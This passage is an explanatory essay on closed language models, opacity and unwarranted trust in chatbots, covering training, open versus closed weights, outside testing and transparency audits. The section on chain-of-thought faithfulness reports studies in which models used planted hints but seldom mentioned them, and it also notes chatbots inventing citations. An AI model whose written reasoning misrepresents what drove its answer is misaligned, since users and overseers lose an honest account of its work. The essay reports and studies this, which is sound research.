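# Closed language models as black boxes, and unwarranted trust in chatbots

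## Closed models, hidden training data and the meaning of trust

A black box is a system that people can observe only through its inputs and outputs. Most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are black boxes to nearly everyone who uses them. The companies keep the underlying language models private, along with most of what went into making them, and even their own engineers usually cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots anyway, and many act on what they read.

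Philosophers and experimenters can both help determine whether people trust chatbots more than they have reason to, and whether secrecy about models and their training data is partly to blame. These questions are easy to muddle because "open", "transparent" and "trust" each have several meanings.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability close to one and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, often hundreds of times.

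The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues call the resulting model a statistical prediction engine.

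The training data is the text, and now often the images and sound, that goes into this process. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the first generation of Apertus, a family of models led by Swiss public institutions, learned from 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. The finished model can't look things up in this text. It has only the traces the text left in its weights, although models do memorise some passages word for word. Pretraining aims at likely continuations, not at truth as such. Likely continuations are usually true where the training text is plentiful and accurate, but the model still produces something fluent where the text is thin or contradictory.

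A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more, as if it were partway through an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chatbot with further training. For Apertus 1.5, this meant fine-tuning on example exchanges, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. The smaller of the two Apertus models also had a final stage of training to align it with a published charter of principles. Much of a chatbot's recognisable manner, such as its politeness, its use of "I" and its steady tone, comes from this later training.

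A chatbot's provider usually puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's question. This text may set the chatbot's name, its tone or the subjects it should avoid. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the overwhelming majority of closed chat products have a hidden and undocumented system prompt, and that Claude is one of the few for which the provider publishes any part of it. The product may also include filters, web search, stored information about the user and reasoning steps that the user never sees. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's output considerably, so an outsider who gets a strange answer cannot tell whether the model, the system prompt or a filter produced it.

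### Closed-weight, open-weight and fully open models

Developers differ in how much of this they release. A closed-weight model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's chat product or programming interface (which lets other software send questions and receive answers). ChatGPT runs on closed-weight models.

An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download and run on their own machines. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

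A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a large recent example, with six models (the biggest has 375 billion parameters), 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of training. Apertus 1.5 and the model family in *Olmo 3*, from the American research institute Ai2, are also fully open.

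| Kind of model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight | private | mostly private | private | the models behind ChatGPT |
| Open-weight | public | often private | often private | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Fully open | public | public | public | K2-Horizon |

Open-weight models cause most of the confusion, because their makers and the press tend to call them just "open". Moonshot AI, for example, subtitled its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* "Advancing Open Intelligence". But releasing a model's weights does not disclose what went into them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) found that 27 open-weight releases met on average only about 5 of 24 criteria for disclosing how the model was pretrained.

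Companies withhold information about their models largely for commercial reasons. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing scarcity of information to language models' change from research objects into competing products. Releasing weights can also be a commercial move. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that it could spread Moonshot's models far beyond the company's own computers and help it compete with American rivals that keep their weights private. Fully open models are rare, and Xu and colleagues, who build one, concede that such models are still less capable than open-weight models. The most capable models of all are closed, so a person who chooses a chatbot for the quality of its answers will usually end up with one whose developer keeps secret how it was made.

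### Two kinds of opacity and three sources

Heersmink and colleagues distinguish between data opacity and algorithmic opacity. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller, but gives the correct one when the question is worded slightly differently. The wrong figure may have been in the training data, or the data may have included too little about the drug. If outsiders do not know what the data are or cannot inspect them, they face data opacity. If nobody, or nobody outside the developer, can explain why the first wording produced the wrong figure, the problem is algorithmic opacity. Heersmink and colleagues add that the two overlap, since a model's behaviour depends partly on its training data.

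Either kind of opacity can also occur without the other. Anyone can search the training data of a fully open model, but nobody can fully explain why it produced a particular sentence. Conversely, a bank might calculate credit scores by adding up six numbers. Its staff could explain every score, but if they had fitted the formula to confidential records, the data would still be opaque to customers.

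Access to training data partly reduces algorithmic opacity. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had used Ai2's fully open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. Outsiders could not repeat that work on a model whose training examples are secret. Such tracing explains where a tendency came from, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

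The sociologist Jenna Burrell had sorted out the causes of opacity years before ChatGPT, with spam filters and handwriting recognition as her main examples. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Burrell named three:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and institutions conceal how their systems work, to protect a competitive advantage or to stop people from gaming them.
- **Lack of technical knowledge.** Reading code and the mathematics behind it is a specialist skill, and most people do not have it.
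- **The scale of the system itself.** A machine-learning system finds its own way of combining a huge number of quantities, and the result need not match any line of reasoning that a person could follow, expert or not.

A developer that releases a model's weights can still withhold the training data, the training code and its reasons for including some sources and leaving out others. And someone who talks to an open-weight model through a company's website still gets that company's system prompt and filters, which are not part of the downloadable file.

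Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve the lack of technical knowledge, since most people can't use a file of numbers. The model's scale also remains a barrier. Reading one weight of Kimi K3.1 Pro every second, day and night, would take nearly 89,000 years, and the reader still wouldn't know why the model gave any particular answer, because a single weight means almost nothing on its own.

Researchers benefit from released weights. They can keep a fixed version of a model, run it without the hidden additions and see the exact probabilities behind each word. They can also study the model's internal calculations. Michaelov and colleagues consider this impossible with a closed model and only sometimes possible with released weights, because it may also require the data or the training code. Ordinary users benefit if such research finds something and they hear about it.

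### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude, a willingness to accept what a chatbot says as true or useful. Reliance is acting on the answer, for example by changing a decision to follow it. They often go together, but a student rushing to meet a deadline may paste in an answer she doubts, and someone else may believe a chatbot's advice about a mountain route but never use it.

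Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Heersmink and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, hold that a trustworthy system is competent at its task and signals where its competence ends. A chatbot that is right 95 times in 100 but delivers the five errors in the same assured tone is competent but signals its limits badly.

Trust is unwarranted when the user has no good grounds for it, even if the system is reliable. A woman might ask a chatbot about her income tax, for example. The chatbot is right 99 times in 100, but she has never checked an answer or seen a test result, and she believes it because it writes like an accountant. She would trust it just as much if it were right 40 times in 100. Reliabilists, a school in the theory of knowledge, would object that a belief from a reliable source can be justified even if the believer knows nothing about the source. Even if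 that is true of her beliefs about her tax return, she has no way of noticing when her questions move on to a subject where the chatbot is poor.

Overreliance, which means following a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, is different from unwarranted trust. A user who knows that a chatbot answered 990 of 1,000 similar questions correctly has good grounds to trust it, but will still occasionally follow a wrong answer.

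Ideally, trust in a chatbot would be calibrated, meaning that it would rise and fall with how reliable the system is on the question at hand. Matching trust to the system's overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and Anna and Ben each accept 80 of the answers. Anna accepts exactly the correct ones. Ben chooses his 80 at random, so on average he accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the right ones.

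| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Anna accepts none of the 20 wrong answers, while Ben accepts 16, only slightly fewer than someone who believes everything would. Yet their average trust is the same, Ben's acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy to the percentage point, and a survey of how far they trust the chatbot might find no difference between them. To detect overreliance, researchers have to count how many right answers and how many wrong answers people accept.

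Anna's record is unrealistic unless she can check every answer, but partial knowledge also helps. Suppose 60 of the questions concern well-known facts, of which the model gets 58 right, and 40 concern obscure ones, of which it gets 22 right. Carla cannot check individual answers, but she knows that the model is less reliable on obscure facts. She accepts all 60 answers on well-known facts and a random 20 of the others. On average she accepts 2 + 9 = 11 wrong answers, five fewer than Ben, at the same overall level of trust. Test results broken down by subject could give her this knowledge. Access to the training data might too, which is why Heersmink and colleagues regard hidden data as an obstacle to calibration.

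Carla also has to want to use what she knows, and the chatbot's manner can affect whether she does. Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities, such as understanding or feeling, to a system. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, the developer's deliberate use of cues that invite it, such as a name, a voice, emotional language or the word "I". Either can occur without the other. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA worked from superficial cues in the user's text, yet people credited it with understanding. Conversely, a user may hear a warm synthetic voice and attribute no human qualities to it. An experimenter who gives a chatbot a name and a voice must therefore still measure whether users came to see it as more human.

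Heersmink and colleagues argue that opacity and anthropomorphism together cause unwarranted trust in chatbots. Users have no means of checking what an opaque chatbot says, and its human-like conversation removes their urge to check.

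## Testing closed models from the outside

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can do little more than ask again. Researchers can try to make up for what the developer keeps private by putting thousands of questions to the same system and looking for patterns. Michaelov and colleagues think such tests of closed systems support far fewer conclusions than people draw from them. The system may change while its name stays the same (the versioning problem), its answers may come from something other than the language model (the credit assignment problem), and it returns only text (the information restriction problem).

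### The versioning problem

A test in March is informative about June only if the system has not changed. OpenAI regularly changes ChatGPT, and it has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. One model name can also cover several models. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, "GPT-4o" referred to three dated versions, and the default could move from one to the next. Companies also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them.

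In early March 2023, Heersmink or a colleague asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815. In July it answered 1502, which is about right. Heersmink and colleagues supposed that the system had learned from users' feedback. That is possible, but OpenAI could also have installed a new version or edited the system prompt. And because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same version could have given both answers. Asking the question twice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

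With more data, outsiders can at least establish that something changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is an address where a company serves one model to other people's software. They asked for one token in return, plus the log probabilities (log *p*) of the likeliest tokens. These numbers wobble even when nobody has touched the model, partly because they depend slightly on what other requests the hardware is handling. So the researchers averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests, did the same for the next 24, and calculated

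S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens. They flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and also stood at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint.

In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes. They had already asked four companies about earlier ones. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

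Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, so the raw count exaggerates the contrast with closed models, but OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate for the whole sample, about six changes would be expected. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers without powerful computers rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies, and think this resolves the versioning problem, but it does so only if the host doesn't change the model. A researcher can be sure of a fixed version only by keeping the file and running it herself. The lack of changes at OpenAI's endpoints doesn't show that ChatGPT is stable, because the endpoints serve programmers and ChatGPT is a separate product with its own additions.

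Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, return log probabilities. A newer method for detecting changes to a model needs only the model's text output. It relies on temperature, T, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. If two tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first against the second are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T). When T is very low, the token with the higher score is almost always chosen, so a slight change to the model usually doesn't show in the output. But if the two scores are equal, each token is chosen half the time, and even a tiny change in either score shifts the odds sharply. With T = 0.001, raising one score by 0.01 moves the odds from even to about 22,000 to 1. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs that produce such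 ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most commercial endpoints, the search takes fewer than 1,500 requests.

Outsiders can also detect when a provider swaps models for some of its customers' requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) detected substitution affecting 10% of requests by sending a few hundred requests. They kept false alarms within their limit at all 26 honest endpoints they tested.

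All of these methods are alarms. They don't identify what changed, or whether the answers got better or worse.

### The credit assignment problem

The system prompt, the filters and the other hidden additions to a chatbot can all affect its answers. So can the rule the software uses to pick each token, which the provider usually doesn't disclose. If the chatbot refuses a question about the lethal dose of a medicine, the refusal may come from the model's training, an instruction in the system prompt or a filter that discarded a good answer, and it may look the same in all three cases.

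Successes are equally hard to attribute. Michaelov and colleagues cite a system that did better at arithmetic once its makers connected it to a calculator. Someone who tested only the combined system would have credited the language model with the improvement. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, reports that when people asked GPT for sad stories in the first person, it tended to supply a happy ending or a moral. A psychologist cannot find out whether this tendency came from human writing or from the company.

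Two episodes from 2025 show how much a chatbot's answers can depend on the software around the model. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, ran three times with altered system prompts on the social network X. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In August, users began to complain about Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that delivers the model, which at their worst affected 16% of requests to one version, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Even with full access to its own system, the company needed weeks to recognize the problem, so a user who sees only a few odd answers has little chance of doing so.

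Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way around the problem for closed systems as companies now offer them. A company could offer access to the bare model, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. Otherwise, researchers can test the whole product and limit their claims to it. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know how often ChatGPT is right about tax, since she uses the whole product too, but it would not help her work out why an answer was wrong.

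### The information restriction problem

A chatbot user sees only the tokens that the software picked, not the probabilities used to pick them. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, and "water", which is absurd. If the chatbot writes "clothes", the researcher learns nothing about either probability. She could ask it which of the two words makes more sense, but that would test its ability to answer questions about sentences, a different skill at which larger and more heavily fine-tuned models seem to have an advantage.

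The restriction matters more when a doctor asks for a diagnosis and needs to know how sure the system is. Most methods of estimating this start from the model's probabilities. A chatbot can write "I am 80% confident", but it produces that sentence in the same way as any other and cannot directly read its own probabilities, so the figure may not match them. Some closed models return the probabilities of a few top tokens to programmers. Michaelov and colleagues know of none today that lets outsiders look up the probability of a word of their choice or reveals the model's internal calculations.

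How much these problems matter depends on the aim of the research. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible, since if a chatbot translates a poem well once, a machine can do it. It is also enough to produce a solution that anyone can verify, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring a closed model's performance is sound only in principle, because someone would first have to solve the versioning problem. Comparing two models fairly also requires solving the credit assignment problem, and explaining a model's behaviour from its outputs requires solving all three problems. Open-weight models are enough for all of these aims. Research into a model's inner mechanisms cannot use closed models and may require more than the weights.

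Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for research on people. Psychologists who want to know how chatbots affect their users should study the chatbots people use, most of which are closed.

### The prime-number dispute

A 2023 dispute over now-obsolete models is still the best illustration of how outside tests can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test consisted of 500 questions like "Is 17077 a prime number?" GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June. Several outlets reported the drop, including Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to prove it.

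But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In their view, all four versions were "equally awful" at the task, and nothing in the study indicated a loss of ability.

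Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. Their revised paper gives these results:

| | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

Here the March version of GPT-4 looks much better than awful. The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and roughly 19 in 20 have a factor below 30. A model could do well on these by recognizing the ones with small factors and calling the rest prime. GPT-4 did not catch all the small factors, since in March it said that 4,323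 is not divisible by 3.

The researchers had told the models to think step by step, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, which is enough for a bare "[No]". The instruction had raised its March score from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made practically no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it gets mostly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change in weeks. The June version might have retained whatever ability the March version had and needed a different prompt to show it. The researchers also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to extra text that the June version put around the code.

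The two sides even interpreted the same answer differently. Asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version produced a list of the primes up to 139, the claim that none of them divides the number, and the correct conclusion that it is prime. Chen and colleagues present this as an example of correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor call it pretending to reason because the model never carries out a division. They admit that the boundary between the two is unclear, and that a list of remainders would have convinced them.

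Chen and colleagues were right that GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal in three months, and such a change could break a programmer's software even if the model still had the underlying ability. But the drop from 97.6% to 2.4% was measured on only one kind of question. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised a similar worry about prompts, that a result may reflect the wording of the question more than anything in the model. Testers can vary the questions and the wording, but they still won't learn why the behaviour changed. "These are black-box models," Zou told reporters, explaining that the team did not know how the architecture or the training data had changed (quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?*, 2023).

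### What outsiders can learn about training data

If a chatbot reproduces many pages of a novel almost word for word, that text was in its training data, because chance is not a plausible explanation for such a match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applies this reasoning to commercial systems. The match has to be long and close enough to make memorisation by far the most plausible explanation. A famous opening line would prove little, because it appears in thousands of other places.

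Extracting a book from a model shows that the model learned from it, but failing to extract a book is no evidence that the developer left it out, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and filters may suppress some of that. Researchers can also look for passages to which a model gives suspiciously high probabilities, but this requires access to the probabilities, and a passage may be likely merely because it is full of stock phrases. Neither method shows how much of the training data was medical research and how much was forum posts. Heersmink and colleagues wonder, for example, whether a chatbot's answer about the hottest planet owes more to astronomy textbooks or to random web pages, and extracting a textbook from the model would not settle that question.

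Hidden training data also make other tests less reliable. If the data included the questions in an exam, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will exaggerate how well it does on new questions. Outsiders cannot check for this overlap. They can write new questions, but they have to keep writing them. So even someone who only wants to see a chatbot's track record may need to know something about its training data to interpret that record correctly.

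### Asking the chatbot about its own training

In August 2023 Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, what data they were trained on. They also asked both to summarize the philosopher Andy Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* and then to say where the information came from. Bard mentioned online articles and essays about the book. When asked which ones, it replied, "As a language model, I'm not able to assist you with that."

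Heersmink and colleagues conclude from Bard's first answer that the summary clearly drew on more than the book. They may well be right, but the answer is weak evidence for it. A model can't look things up in its training data, so it probably generates statements about its own training the same way it generates any other text. Those statements may come from web pages about chatbots, from example answers that the company wrote for fine-tuning, or from the system prompt. Such systems also make up sources easily. In the same conversations, ChatGPT and Bard were asked for an essay with references on the theory that tools can form part of a person's mind. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent 2018 article by B. Hutchinson, and Bard cited a nonexistent 2012 book by J. Sutton and P. Levy.

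A company can train its chatbot to describe its training data correctly, but the description is then only as reliable as the company's own word. Users can, however, check links from a live web search. When Bard named Marie Curie as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, it linked to a Wikipedia page that the user could open to check the claim.

### What released weights leave unexplained

Testing a model from the outside is useful even when its inside is open to inspection. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) imagine a new kind of model that beats all the others. Anyone may inspect it, and its training data are public, but it is so expensive that nobody can train a second one, and small copies lack its interesting abilities. Researchers could record everything that happens inside it and still not know what to look for, because they have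 no good vocabulary for what such models do. Something similar happened with an earlier type of network, the LSTM, which the field abandoned without ever having a theory of how language models built on it worked. Holtzman and colleagues recommend starting with behaviour. For example, people first noticed that language models copy names and phrases from earlier in a text, and this led others to find the parts of the network that do the copying.

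Research on models' internals has made progress on single answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) follows a model token by token to see when the answer forms internally, and compares this with when the answer appears in the model's written reasoning. Other researchers have identified which sentences of such reasoning affect the final answer. These methods work in favourable cases, but they are still far from explaining why a chatbot gave one dose of a painkiller rather than another.

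Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and chatbots sometimes display it. This text looks like the explanation that users of opaque algorithms otherwise lack, so it matters whether it matches the process behind the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information in the question reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when it bypasses them, in which case the steps may still look sensible.

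To detect the shortcut, experimenters ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that some authority favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint made the difference, and an honest account of the reasoning would mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues (not the group from the prime-number dispute), reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a test by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

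Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful varies with the model and the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the written steps and checks whether they carry through to what follows. If an error makes no difference, the model was not relying on that step. According to research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model that can name the capital of France at once doesn't need to write out its reasoning, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without written steps.

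According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), displayed reasoning counts as an explanation only if its steps affect the conclusion and include every critical factor behind it. The planted hints show why the second condition is needed, since every written step may affect the conclusion while the account still omits the decisive influence. The paper warns that in a legal case, a model could produce plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias from its training data. A correct result doesn't prove how it was reached either. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly, but not in the way most people do.

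Displayed reasoning can still be useful to users. Someone who can follow a proof line by line can accept the theorem regardless of how the model found it. The danger is that readers who can't check the steps will take their presence as a sign that the system is reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* attributes misplaced trust to this appearance of faithfulness.

### Why companies keep their models closed

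The most obvious reason companies withhold weights is that rivals could download them and sell the same product without having paid for the training. Even partial access can reveal parts of a model. Chauvin and colleagues mention that outsiders have used log probabilities to work out the internal dimensions of a commercial model and reconstruct one of its layers. Refusing to return log probabilities therefore protects such details, but it also prevents outsiders from running the cheapest test for unannounced changes.

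Companies can also cite the risk of misuse as a reason to keep models closed. A company that runs its own model can filter dangerous requests, close abusers' accounts and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this, and they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. One reply is that capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are already available, so keeping one more model closed prevents less harm than it used to. That reply weakens as the capability gap between closed and open models grows. Critics can also object that keeping a model closed protects the public only from misuse by outsiders. xAI itself blamed employees for two of the three Grok incidents.

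Legal exposure is another motive for secrecy. A published list of training texts would give evidence to authors who believe a company copied their books, and to people whose personal information ended up in the data. The motive is understandable, but it is hardly an argument that the people denied this information should accept. Secrecy also protects the company less than it might seem, because outsiders can extract memorised passages from the model.

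Michaelov and colleagues report that critics object to the secrecy on grounds of accountability, safety, reliability and innovation. Their own requests include letting users choose an exact version of a model, keep access to it for a reasonable period, and have some assurance that it is labelled correctly. A company could grant all of this without releasing any weights, and its competitors, abusive users and opponents in court would learn almost nothing from it.

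## Audits of what developers publish

Developers could publish much of what outsiders struggle to find out by testing. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard documents for this purpose, which companies have adopted unevenly. The European Union and California now require some of the same information by law. Someone wondering whether to believe a chatbot about a painkiller can read most of this information for free, but it is much less clear that reading it would help her.

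### Datasheets, cards and specifications

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where manufacturers ship each component with a sheet listing its operating limits. They wanted anyone who compiles a dataset to answer questions about why it exists, what it contains and lacks, how people collected and cleaned it, which uses to avoid, and who will correct its errors. The datasheets are mainly for engineers deciding whether to train a model on the data.

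A model card describes the finished model. Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to state a model's intended uses and break down test results by the kinds of people and conditions it would encounter. One example card, for a program that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling, gave error rates by age and gender. Users could see from it that the program too often judged older men to be smiling when they were not, and so know to doubt it in those cases.

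A model card works for the smile detector because the program does only one task. People ask chatbots about tax, painkillers and divorce, and no card could cover everything they ask. Developers therefore report scores on a selection of standard tests, but a high score in graduate-level physics is weak evidence that a chatbot will answer questions about dosages correctly.

System cards cover the whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model, and usually describe what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. Their likely readers are regulators, safety researchers and journalists. Meta published a system card in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 made the format familiar for language models.

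A behaviour specification sets out what the developer wants the model to do. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The 2025 version included an instruction to express uncertainty when a question went beyond what the model knew. Outsiders can use such a document to distinguish intended behaviour from faults. If ChatGPT bluffs, for example, OpenAI can't claim that it intended this. But the document only describes aims, so outsiders can't learn from it how often the model achieves them.

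### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large model on which people build other products, such as chatbots. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have graded the makers of these models on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as how people use the model and which uses the company forbids.

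The researchers asked companies to file their own reports, and seven did. They searched for public information on the other six themselves, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They discussed the rest, sent the results to the companies and considered their replies, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

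All points count equally. A company earns one for publishing the organisation chart of its model-building teams and one for disclosing what subjects its training data cover, though the second would be far more useful to someone trying to judge an answer. Companies earn points for disclosure whatever its content, so one that publishes poor test results gets the same credit as one that publishes excellent ones. The researchers do not verify that disclosures are true.

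IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The makers of the three best-known chatbots came in between: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

The companies were least open about their training data. Five indicators cover its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party can inspect it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it from the description. The companies scored 15% on these indicators on average, and eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero. They did better at disclosing how they had acquired the data, with 31%, but only IBM named the sources it had licensed.

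Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests of their models. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so memorised answers may have inflated the scores. Only four companies published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suspect commercial motives, since good capability scores attract customers, while risk reports could lead to lawsuits.

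The paper also harshly criticizes the older formats, because many companies that publish a model card or technical report leave out even the model's size and basic design.

### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before the researchers rounded it down), but this does not mean the industry became a third more secretive within a year.

The researchers did not score the same companies both times. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, graded 14 developers. Nine of them returned in 2025, five dropped out and four others joined. The published scores are enough to separate these effects:

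| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

The nine returning companies lost about 6 points on average, and the other 11 points of the decline came from the change in membership. The group behind StarCoder, a code-writing model, had come first in 2024 with 85 and was among the developers that left. The newcomers were DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and the two companies that tied for last, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

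Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because the researchers had kept only nine indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and added 55 new ones. Some of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes were lenient. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, and it can often earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information.

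Mistral and Anthropic also stopped filing their own reports, which companies often use to disclose information for the first time. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18. The other eight companies lost only about 2 points on average, as big gains at IBM and Writer offset big losses at Meta and OpenAI.

Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. It had also explained in its GPT-4 system card how it detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users, but its card for the 2025 model o3 had very little on the subject. New indicators can't account for any of these changes. Some companies did disclose less, but the fall of 17 points is a poor measure of how much.

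The evidence that scores were low in 2025 is stronger than the evidence that they fell. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers models that companies have since replaced, such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

### Open weights at Meta

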